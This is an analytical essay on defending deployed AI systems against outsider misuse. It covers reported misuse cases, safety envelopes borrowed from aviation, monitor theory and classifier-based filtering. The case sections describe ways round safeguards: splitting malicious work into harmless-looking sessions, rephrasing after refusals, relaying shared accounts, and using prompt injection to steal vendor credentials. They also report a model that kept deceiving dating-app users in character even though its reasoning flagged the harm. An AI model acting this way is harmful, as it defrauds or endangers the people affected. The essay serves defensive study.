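# Protecting deployed AI systems against malicious use by outsiders: safety envelopes and supervision

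## How outsiders misuse AI systems in use

Protecting deployed AI systems against malicious use by outsiders is the part of AI safety and security that deals with people who had no role in building or running a system but use it for fraud, espionage, repression or other harm. The two main protections are safety envelopes and supervision regimes. A safety envelope is a set of enforced limits on who may use a system, what it will answer and what it may do. Under a supervision regime, someone monitors how people use the system and can intervene. How well either works depends first on how the outsider gains access, because a company that can detect one kind of access may be unable to detect another.

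### The system and the parties around it

The core of any AI system is a model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of data to produce text, code, images or decisions. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer. Most people don't have the weights and instead use a hosted service, sending requests over the internet to a model that computes the answers in a data centre. A person usually does this by logging in to a chat page, while a company's software uses an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the customer to bill. An agent is a model that someone has connected to tools such as email, a code editor or a payment system and allowed to take actions.

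Four parties are involved in a deployed AI system. The developer trains the model. Much of the public record comes from reports by three developers, Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). The deployer uses a model in its own product or business, as a bank does with a customer-service assistant. The cloud host owns the machines, and the user makes the requests. One firm can fill several of these roles, and each party can see different things. A developer that hosts its own model can normally inspect requests and answers, except where a customer has a zero data retention contract, under which the developer keeps no record of them. A deployer knows who its customers are and which tools its agent can reach. A cloud host that only rents out machines sees an account, a payment and a processing load.

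### Who counts as an outsider

An outside actor is a person or group that neither developed the AI system nor runs the service, and uses it for harm. Misuse means deliberate use to cause harm, so a clerk who misprices an insurance policy because he trusted a chatbot's wrong answer has had an accident. An agent that wipes a database when nobody told it to has misbehaved. If a stranger hid the instruction to wipe the database in a document the agent read, the deletion is misuse, though the two cases can look the same in the logs. David Stiefel distinguished misuse from misbehavior in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, where he wrote that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a long collection of cases published that September, was "not a story about AI systems running amok".

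Misuse by the developer, or by a government that has bought the system for that purpose, is a different problem. In these cases the developer, which would normally enforce the limits, either wants to cross them or has signed a contract that lets the government do so. The remedies lie in public law and the developer's internal controls. A state actor without such a contract is still an outsider. For example, Anthropic describes an actor, probably a Chinese municipal cyber police unit, that used Claude to track politically sensitive incidents and write daily reports on them. Anthropic banned its accounts.

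An employee who uses the employer's subscription to write phishing emails is harder to classify. The firm's security department would call this person an insider, but in relation to the AI system the employee is an ordinary user with a login, and so an outsider. An administrator who writes the standing instructions for the firm's agent and can switch off its logs does run the service, and so is not an outsider. The classification depends on control over the safeguards, regardless of who employs the person. The case also shows why the developer and the employer need each other, since the developer may see only a respectable company's API key, while the employer can find out who was using it.

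### A valid account and a harmful purpose

The simplest way to misuse an AI system is to sign up and lie. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a case in which a group that Google calls UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a security expert, then used it to look for flaws in router software that would let an attacker in without logging in. The lie is useful because honest security researchers ask for the same thing.

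Another method is to split the work into smaller tasks. An Iranian actor who was building malware and phishing pages used free Claude accounts across 16 single-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found that its safeguards were less effective when the actor broke the work into harmless-looking web-development tasks and spread them over later sessions.

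Sometimes misuse can't be detected from any single exchange. A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps that were advertised as offering conversations with real people, but Claude played most of the partners. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep messaging. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few of these, Claude's written reasoning identified the harm, but it still replied in character. The studio was an outsider to Anthropic but also the deployer of the apps, so it was defrauding the users it was best placed to protect.

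The developer has the best chance of catching an account holder of this kind, because it can refuse a request, compare one account's requests over weeks, and close the account. App stores and social networks get another chance when the product reaches the public. The dating studio had also prepared for app store review, with a component that switched on only while Apple or Google was reviewing the app.

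Closing an account does little to hinder a well-organised group. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one China-linked group try to use a public script that registers premium AI accounts in bulk, gets past bot checks, and immediately cancels the subscriptions. Another pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a relay, a server that passes on many people's requests under shared logins. The developer then sees the relay and has to guess who is using it.

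### Someone else's account or agent

Attackers can avoid signing up for an account by using a stolen API key. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist wrote a scanner that searched publicly posted software packages for keys their owners had left inside, tested each one, and rotated among the working keys so that the attack traffic blended with the owners' own. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The target list had 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and the hacktivist broke into at least 14 of them. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-extortion group, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. According to Anthropic, a stolen key gives a thief something to resell, computing power at someone else's expense, and cover, because the activity appears under the rightful owner's name.

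When an outsider uses a customer's key, the customer is more likely than the developer to notice, because it knows what its own software normally does and sees the bill. The developer also sees the strange requests, but they come from an account it has reason to trust. Either of them can cancel the key.

An outsider can also take over the agent without breaking into the account. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in a web page or a file can act as a command, an attack called prompt injection. A Russian-speaking criminal group that had earlier broken into hotel-booking platforms used prompt injection to extract credentials from an AI vendor's automated testing environment, including the vendor's keys to several AI providers. The group used those keys to continue its attacks, then tried similar techniques on roughly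 thirty AI companies in about four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to gain that access failed.

The deployer can do the most here, because it decides what its agent reads, which secrets the agent holds and which actions need a person's approval. The developer can train the model to resist planted commands but does not control the rest. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that attackers had found no breakthrough against the core security of the leading models and were attacking the software around them. Attackers had disguised malicious packages as add-ons for OpenClaw, a widely used agent. In March, a criminal group had compromised LiteLLM, which many companies use to connect to several AI providers and which therefore handles those companies' keys.

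### A private copy of the model

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it themselves without an account. The developer doesn't receive their requests and has no account to ban.

In the clearest example, a consultant probably based in Bamako used Claude as the main engineering workforce to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Part of it writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and the warrant requirement for this was removed at the operator's request. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended the design work, but the company acknowledges that the ban did not affect the finished platform, which runs on local models on the intelligence service's premises.

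As that case shows, outsiders can combine these routes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. A platform serving virologists automated the choice of model, switching to more permissive ones for requests that Claude would refuse. A lab can also copy a model indirectly through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million such exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models, and warns that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model made this way.

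When an outsider runs a private copy of a model, the people who might notice misuse are further removed from the model. They include the victims, the police, security researchers who come across the tools, and a cloud host if the outsider rents machines. They often have to work from traces. Google's analysts found a criminal group's script for getting around two-factor login and concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped to write it, partly because the code read like a textbook and contained an invented severity score. They did not think the model was Gemini. In November, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reported that Google had found an attack system on a server its operator had left exposed, next to data stolen from victims. The system analyzed newly released software updates, identified the flaws they fixed, and attacked machines that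 had not yet installed them.

### What the developers have reported

In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and two dozen co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, forecasting how criminals and states might use AI against computers, people and political life. They relied largely on scenarios because few real cases existed.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which the AI carried out attacks largely by itself. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and then disrupted it. A year later, it was finding AI used this way by every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. One Russian-speaking espionage actor, whom Anthropic connects to the group known as Midnight Blizzard, had agents check whether security products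 recognised its malware. If the products did, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. The actor targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results.

The September 2026 report covers December 2025 to August 2026. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's most capable model families, Fable and Mythos. The safeguards performed unevenly before any ban, as these cases from the report show.

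| Actor | Aim | What the safeguards stopped | What got through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Many requests | Software work split across sessions; a rocket test followed and apparently failed |
| Two units tied to Iranian security agencies | Tools to identify and profile Iranians | Explicit profiling and propaganda requests | Many requests for surveillance software |
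| Russian-speaking operator in Bangui | Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | A request to name real people as militants | News scripts and staff contracts demanding political loyalty |
| Chinese police academy student | A report on suppressing unrest | The first request | After rephrasing, guidance naming ten private citizens for "control" |
| Virologists on a reseller's platform | Grant application to enhance the chikungunya virus | Every exchange on the application | Later, editing help with the research write-ups |
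| Researcher on avian influenza | Planning experiments on adaptation to mammals | Use of the stronger models | Weeks of help from two weak models |
| Customer of a reseller | Grant application on how orthopoxviruses evade immunity | Nothing | A complete draft in about an hour |

Requests that state a harmful aim mostly fail, but the same work often succeeds when it is split into ordinary-looking requests. The research in the last three rows is dual-use, meaning that it could serve a vaccine or a weapon, and Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. It documents evasion of its access rules, but misuse in the strict sense remains unproven in these cases. The chikungunya case also shows that a ban can be short-lived, as the platform's operator was back within days.

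OpenAI's reports tend to focus on fraud and propaganda. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams and covert influence campaigns. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June, describes two clusters of banned accounts, probably Chinese, one of which blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. In August, the company banned accounts used for romance and investment fraud from Poipet in Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The Russians had set up a fake research centre and, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, hired Latin Americans who apparently did not know whom they were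 working for.

The developers selected all of this evidence. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, so readers cannot work out from them how common misuse is or what share of it the company catches. Anthropic disrupted every case it describes, but that does not measure its success, because an operation it never noticed could not appear. The company also has commercial reasons to look vigilant. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) noted that it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. It does publish unflattering details, such as the dating apps, and details suggesting that some misuse had little effect. For example, a French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified drew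 little visible response from real readers.

Harm is even harder to count. Anthropic cannot track an influence campaign once the material leaves Anthropic's platform, and Matthews reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system on the exposed server had successfully attacked. The closest the September report comes to a denominator is a review of 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, which found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

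## What a safety envelope is

In most of the cases above, the developer already had a rule against what the outsider was doing, and the outcome depended on how well that rule was enforced. Engineers have built enforced limits into other machines for decades. The word "envelope" comes from aviation, where it means the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft stays controllable and intact.

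### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Airbus' *Flight envelope protection* (2023) describes how the limits work on a fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers sit between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers track speed, pitch, bank, the load on the airframe and the angle at which the wing meets the air. If a command would push one of these past its limit, the computers hold the aircraft at the limit. Airbus reports that accidents from loss of control in flight are down 89% for the latest generations of airliners with this protection, though those aircraft also differ from older ones in other ways. The protection keeps working after any single failure, but several failures can disable some or all of it.

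In *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, a paper for the Air Line Pilots Association, Captain Ron Rogers (1999) called the Airbus design a hard limit because the pilot can't exceed it. Boeing used soft limits. As a Boeing pilot nears the limit, the controls get heavier and warnings sound, but the pilot can still exceed it by continuing to pull. Aviation Today (1999) gave the example of a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead. With soft limits, the pilot can pull more than 2.5 g, the normal design limit, and risk bending the aircraft to avoid hitting the ground.

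The case for an override is that designers can't foresee everything. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway and skidded. Its software locked out reverse thrust until both main wheels carried weight, which they didn't at first, and the aircraft ran out of runway. Rogers argues that the lockout, which was meant to prevent a pilot's mistake, introduced a designer's mistake instead. Limits also depend on sensors, which can fail. Rogers mentions lightning strikes that welded both of an aircraft's angle sensors in place and set off false stall warnings.

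Rogers' committee also compared an Airbus A330, which has hard limits, with a Boeing 777, which has soft ones, in simulated escapes from rising ground. The soft limits gave no distinct advantage in this emergency, which the designers of the hard limits had planned for. Pilots got more consistent results in the Airbus, and got them faster, because they could pull the stick all the way back without fear of stalling. The evaluation team still preferred soft limits, but Rogers described this preference as a subjective judgement about situations nobody had foreseen.

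This debate assumes that the pilot wants to land safely. A fraudster would use an override if given one, so a soft limit that any user can override does very little against misuse. Either someone else has to control the override, or the user has to pass a check of identity and purpose before using it.

### Operating conditions for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have an operational design domain, the conditions in which their makers designed them to work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the usual definition, which covers the environment, geography, time of day and features of the road. For example, a car might be designed to drive itself only in one city, in daylight and without snow. According to guidance from the University of York, the car must also detect when these conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, for example by handing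 control back to a human driver.

Regulators have applied this idea to autonomous vehicles. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes draft United Nations rules under which manufacturers define the domain and build a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe in that domain. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June.

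In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Heidy Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the operational design domain to AI in general. A stated domain would outline the "safety envelope" against which developers and auditors could look for hazards. Khlaaf argued that without one, nobody can properly assess the safety of a general-purpose model, because it has too many possible uses. The proposal carries over well to AI, but one large difference is that outsiders often disguise their requests, whereas nobody disguises bad weather to get a car to drive.

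### Products that resist their own user

Some ordinary products have to guard against their own users. Many colour copiers, for example, will not copy banknotes. Central banks print a pattern of small rings on many notes, and software in the copier stops the job when it detects the pattern. It stops art teachers as well as counterfeiters, because it has no information about what the copy is for. The copier's task is also unusually easy, because central banks design the notes to be recognisable, whereas harmful requests to an AI system carry no such mark.

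DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, used to do something similar with airspace. Its software compared the drone's satellite position with a map of airports, prisons and other sensitive sites, and the drone would not take off in a restricted zone unless the operator had obtained an unlock. In January 2025, DJI replaced the block in the United States with a warning that operators can dismiss. It reasoned that operators are responsible for flying lawfully, and that drones now broadcast an identification signal that helps the authorities enforce the rules.

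In aviation terms, DJI replaced a hard limit with a soft one and left enforcement to supervision. The warning still helps a hobbyist who has not noticed the airport, but it does not stop someone delivering drugs to a prison. The deterrent for that person is the risk of being traced.

### The parts of an envelope for AI

A safety envelope for an AI system has four dimensions: who may use the system, what they may ask, what actions it may take, and under what conditions and in what volume. Each dimension needs a boundary, a measurement that shows when someone is about to cross it, and a response. The following example shows how this could work at an imaginary bank whose AI customer-service agent can move money.

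| Dimension | Boundary | Measurement | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who | Customers of the bank | A valid login | Refuse the connection |
| What they ask | The bank's products and the customer's own accounts | A score from a classifier, a model that rates requests for signs of misuse | Decline, or pass the customer to an employee |
| What the agent does | Transfers of up to €500 a day | A running total in the payment system | Hold the transfer until an employee approves it |
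| Conditions and volume | 60 requests an hour | A counter | Slow the session, then suspend it |

The €500 limit is hard for the customer but soft for the employee, who can approve a larger transfer. An envelope with a sensible boundary can still fail if the measurement behind it is weak. If the running total resets with each new login, a thief can take €500 every time he logs in. The hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys also exploited a weak measurement. The developers meant to admit paying customers, but they checked the keys, and the stolen keys were valid.

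Other papers use similar terms, but not always in the sense above. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a "behavioral envelope" as the permitted behaviour of an application built from agents, with separate software to enforce it, which is close to that sense. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) uses "operational envelope" for the declared acceptable range of a system's behaviour in an evaluation. This range determines which answers a test covers, and it need not be enforced once the system is in use.

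### Usage policies, trained refusals and red lines

A usage policy is a set of terms that users agree to. OpenAI's policy for Daybreak, its programme that gives vetted security professionals wider use of its models, forbids cyber abuse, including dual-use activities "carried out with malicious intent". A policy can refer to intent because people apply it, often after the event, when they have had time to gather evidence. An automatic limit has to work from whatever information is available before the model answers.

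Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) lists this training separately from the usage policy and the classifiers that monitor for suspicious activity. Refusal training is a useful safeguard, and was probably part of why Claude refused most of the Iranian malware builder's openly malicious requests. On its own, though, it sets no written boundary. The model that does the work also decides whether to do it, so a prompt that misleads it about the work will often mislead it about whether to refuse. An envelope therefore needs some limits that hold even when the model is willing to help. Luo and Leon-Garcia put their envelope in separate software so that it works "without relying on any individual agent's self-restraint".

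In policy debate, a "red line" is something that AI must never do, or that people must never do with it. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by members of its council on the future of AI, says that a good red line should be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere. Its examples include advising on weapons of mass destruction. The council members concede that this line is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge.

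A developer that accepts this red line still has to decide which chemistry questions to block, and it will normally block some whose answers would be far from enough to build a weapon. Aircraft designers leave a similar margin. Rogers notes that they set normal limits some way inside the "never exceed" limits because pilots are imprecise.

### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules are impossible to enforce by watching a system and stopping it. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider considered a monitor that observes a program's steps as it runs and can halt it before the next step. The monitor has no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can enforce a rule only if every breach can be detected at a definite point in the run and nothing afterward can undo it.

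Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property. In symbols, let Γ be the set of runs that obey the rule, σ a run, σ[..i] its first i steps, and τ any continuation. Then Γ is a safety property if

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

In words, every run that breaks the rule has an opening stretch that no continuation can rescue.

A monitor can enforce the rule "send no messages after reading a file," for example. It only has to record whether the program has read a file. Once the program has done so, the monitor halts it the next time it tries to send a message.

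The rule "every customer who pays eventually gets the service" does not qualify. However long the customer has waited, the service might still arrive, so the monitor can never establish a breach. Halting the program would only guarantee that the customer gets nothing. A deadline in seconds would create a definite moment of breach, but the monitor still couldn't enforce it, because stopping the program doesn't stop time from passing. So the theorem's condition is necessary but not sufficient for enforcement.

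More capable monitors can enforce more rules. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A monitor that can hold a payment back until the confirmation arrives can enforce this rule, but a gate that must allow or block each irreversible action as it comes up can't. Ray also applies the theory to an AI assistant that sends email and moves money. Software can check a daily payment cap exactly by adding up the amounts. A rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients is harder to check, because it requires judging whether the text contains personal information, and some of those judgments will be wrong.

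Schneider's work helps explain two of the problems in the misuse cases. One is that a user can split a task into harmless-looking pieces. If the monitor treats each session as a separate run, a task spread over ten sessions may never produce a breach. If it treats the account's whole history as one run, the breach can appear in session ten. Spreading the task over ten accounts also defeats this approach, unless someone links the accounts.

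Schneider assumes that the monitor can stop the program and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. These assumptions fail when someone runs a private copy of an open-weight model on their own machine, because they control both the program and the monitor and can delete any monitor that came with the download.

Schneider also points out that a monitor can enforce a difficult rule indirectly, by enforcing a stricter one that implies it. However, the stricter rule also forbids some harmless runs. In the extreme case, a monitor could enforce every prohibition by blocking every action.

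### Why the boundary can't be malice itself

The rule that developers would really like to enforce is "no malicious use". It fails for a more basic reason than the payment rule does. Schneider's theorem is about rules that sort runs into good and bad ones, and two runs can be identical in every step while one user is malicious and the other isn't. The argument goes like this:

1. An automatic limit can respond only to something that someone or something can observe.
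2. What makes a use malicious is the user's purpose.
3. The purpose seldom shows in the request or the action.
4. So the designer has to draw the boundary at observable stand-ins for malice, such as the topic, the tool, the target, the volume or the user's identity.

Suppose a company hires a security tester to examine its software, and a thief has stolen a copy of the same code. Both paste the code into a chatbot and write "find vulnerabilities in my code", which is OpenAI's own example of an ambiguous request. Both would probably get the same list of flaws, which the tester's client would fix and the thief would use to break in. A filter that receives only the text has to treat the two requests alike. Blocking them stops the tester as well (a false block), and allowing them helps the thief (a miss).

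The only false thing the thief needs to say about himself is the word "my". Many attackers say more, as UNC2814 did when it told Gemini to act as a security expert. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) analysed real requests to chatbots and found that people asked for defensive help, such as checking whether a link is safe, and for offensive help, such as writing malicious code.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). A model that writes a persuasive email cannot detect whether it is for marketing or phishing, because the rest of the scheme exists only in the attacker's own software. They conclude that controls on the model will either be too restrictive or fail against adversaries, and that the main defences belong elsewhere, such as in email filters.

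I think the premises support a weaker conclusion than that.

The word "seldom" in premise 3 allows for exceptions. Some wrongdoers do state their aims or ask for things with hardly any lawful use, such as help with stealing credentials. A stand-in can also misjudge some people and still stop a useful share of the harm. The size of that share depends on the stand-in and can't be worked out from the argument alone.

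### How far context reveals purpose

One objection is that a developer judging a request can also consider who is asking, what they asked last week and what they do with the answer.

*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) works out what this kind of evidence can establish. Its main example is a hospital, where staff may use medical records only for purposes such as treatment. The method assumes that people plan how to achieve their purposes. For each permitted purpose, the auditor works out which plans would serve it best, leaving out steps that contribute nothing, and compares them with the log. If none of the plans for a purpose could have produced the logged behaviour, that purpose was not the reason for it.

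A log of someone's actions can disprove the purpose they claim, but it can't prove it. Suppose a physician sends a patient's record to his own private practice, which analyses X-rays. If he sent it before taking the X-ray, he can't have done it for treatment, because the practice had nothing to analyse. If he sent it afterwards, he may have wanted a diagnosis or a fee, and the log would look the same in both cases.

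The same holds for the tester and the thief. If the tester's contract covers three servers and the user starts asking about a fourth, a developer that has seen the contract has grounds to step in. A request for help with selling customer records would be stronger evidence. But a thief who behaves like a tester until the last step provides no evidence before then, and by that point he already has the list of flaws. The method also needs a good model of honest work, and Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge difficulties when someone acts for several purposes at once.

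Context that comes from the user is weaker evidence, because the user can make it up. Models also respond to it inconsistently. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of requests, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. Each answer was scored for helpfulness from 0 to 1, with 0 for any unsafe answer. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56, and the average across models was 0.42. Small changes in the wording of ambiguous requests could also tip a model from a safe answer to an unsafe one. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect score would only show that a model responds correctly to the purpose in the text, and a malicious user can hide their purpose by sending the benign version.

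Evidence that the user can't easily invent, such as a verified employer or months of consistent work, is more useful. Ray proves that, for a fixed body of information, no rule can improve the trade-off between false blocks and misses beyond a certain limit. More information can improve the trade-off, but only if it helps distinguish malicious users from legitimate ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model with extensive access to a user's personal information could judge intent better, but object that this creates a new store of data to steal and violates the security principle of granting each system only the access it needs. A user's history is also sometimes unavailable because the customer has a zero data retention contract or the requests arrive through a relay.

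So the objection is partly right. Context catches careless users and gives developers better proxies than the text of a request. It works badly against a patient impostor or someone using a stolen account, because their context looks legitimate. OpenAI asks Daybreak applicants for extra identification and details of their professional use, but *Request Daybreak Access* says these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

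## Filtering requests and answers

A developer that hosts its own model can check a request before the model answers it, and check the answer before the user reads it. Users can hide their purpose, so these checks look for subjects and tasks that would be dangerous if a malicious user got help with them. Suppose a pharmacology student asks a chatbot how snake venom lowers blood pressure. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of venom, so this is an ordinary question for the course. A filter might still block it, because filters often block questions about toxins.

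### From request to response

Developers train the model itself to refuse some requests by showing it examples of what to decline, and by rewarding answers that people, or another model applying written rules, judge acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that this training changes a model's behaviour without removing the underlying ability, so rewording a request can sometimes get an answer. In an early case described in Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, OpenAI spent six months on safety measures for GPT-4 and cut rule-breaking responses by 82%, yet users got around the measures within 24 hours of release.

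Developers therefore add classifiers, which are usually much smaller models. A classifier scores how likely a request is to be harmful, and the system blocks any request that scores above a threshold. Anthropic trains its classifiers from what it calls a constitution, a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. One example in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes sample requests and answers for each category, and the developers then translate, reword and disguise them so the classifier learns to recognise them in many forms. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on its Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so the student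 could trigger them by attaching a lecture handout.

Another classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. It revises its score after each token (a word or piece of a word), so it can cut off an answer mid-sentence. The cutoff also depends on the surrounding software working correctly. In one of Anthropic's tests, an implementation error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, and the only attack that looked like a complete success depended on that error. Some answers also look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by using an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request.

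Running an extra language model over every exchange is expensive, so developers use a cheap check to decide which exchanges need a costly one. Cunningham and colleagues built theirs from numbers that the main model computes anyway. At each token t, the model produces a long list of internal values, ψₜ, and a formula called a linear probe turns them into a probability of harm:

pₜ = σ(w·ψₜ + b)

Training sets the numbers w and b, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. In an example from the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system averages the score over recent tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it. If the average is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight. On real traffic, the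 probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system therefore cleared more than 99% of the exchanges that reached the separate classifier. OpenAI has used a similar system, in which a fast first model only determines whether the text is about biology.

When the final score passes the threshold, the system can refuse, give a limited answer that leaves out working detail, pass the request to a weaker model, or flag the account. Fable usually passes biology requests to Opus 5, a less capable Claude model, and requests about offensive security techniques to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice of the switch. The student would probably still get a good answer about venom, so a handover inconveniences a lawful user less than a refusal. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning get no answer from any model. Anthropic also charges for some blocked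 requests, including those its biology classifier stops, so that probing the filter costs an attacker money. Flagging the account is most useful against harm spread over many requests, which monitoring is meant to address.

### The trade-off between false blocks and misses

A filter can make two kinds of error, blocking a lawful request or admitting a harmful one. Suppose the classifier scores the student's question at 0.40 and a poisoner's carefully worded question at 0.35. A threshold of 0.30 blocks both, and a threshold of 0.50 admits both. A threshold between the two scores, such as 0.38, blocks the student and admits the poisoner. As long as the scores of lawful and harmful requests overlap, moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Reducing both requires a better classifier or more information.

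The right threshold depends on how much damage each kind of error does. If a miss does M times as much damage as a false block, blocking is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 1/(M + 1). For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, M is enormous, and it makes sense to block requests that are almost certainly innocent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this policy as a "safety margin", meaning that the company blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also protects against some attacks, because a user who gets slightly past the filter may reach only harmless material.

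Because malicious requests are rare, a filter blocks far more lawful requests than malicious ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are malicious, and its filter blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 0.1% of the lawful ones. Each day the filter blocks 9 malicious requests and about 10,000 lawful ones, so about 0.09% of its blocks are correct. If 10,000 of the requests were malicious, almost half of the same filter's blocks would be correct.

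The filter makes about 1,100 false blocks for each malicious request it catches, so a block is very weak evidence against the person who sent the request. Banning every blocked account would remove more than a thousand lawful users for each malicious one. Even blocking the requests is justified only if catching one malicious request does more good than those false blocks do harm, which is doubtful for a filter against rude poems and easy to accept for one against biological weapons.

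One remedy is to filter only a narrow subject. If all 10 malicious requests fall within a subject that makes up 1% of traffic, a filter for that subject alone makes the same 9 catches with about 100 false blocks, and about 8% of its blocks are correct. But lawful requests within the subject resemble the harmful ones, so the error rate there will be higher. An error rate of 5% would produce 5,000 false blocks a day, nearly all of them affecting the same group of specialists. An average over all traffic hides this, because someone who asks for recipes may never trigger the filter while a virologist triggers it daily. Broader filters can also make more errors. Sharma and colleagues found that a filter for chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to refusals, while one built by the same methods for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false-positive rate of about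 1.74%.

The other remedy is to check again before blocking. Suppose a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines the 10,009 flagged requests, confirms 90% of the malicious ones and clears 99% of the lawful ones. The filter then blocks about 8 malicious requests and 100 lawful ones. That is far fewer false blocks, but the filter now misses about two malicious requests a day instead of one. These figures also assume that the second classifier is as accurate on flagged requests as on average ones, and flagged requests may be harder to classify because they already looked suspicious enough to fail the first check.

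### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. Besides classifiers, Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and later analysis of stored traffic as further layers. When any one layer can stop a request, an attacker has to get past all of them. For two layers A and B, the chance of that is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

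If two layers of filtering each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, 1% of attacks get through both. Multiplying the miss rates is valid only in that case. If the second layer misses exactly the attacks that the first misses, 10% get through and the second layer stops no additional attacks. Each layer also blocks some lawful requests that the others would have allowed, so false blocks accumulate.

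Sharma and colleagues measured the layers one at a time, using a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break an early version of the system. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no safety training, and about 14% against one with refusal training. Adding a classifier on the request cut this to 2%, and adding another on the answer cut it to 0.5%. Refusal training contributed little here, but the testers had written these prompts to get past safeguards, so the figures don't measure how well it works against ordinary, direct requests.

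Classifiers trained on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different checks ranked a set of attacks and found that the probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, though the probe's errors were still correlated with the classifier's. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, possibly because the probe uses the main model's internal values while the classifier uses the text.

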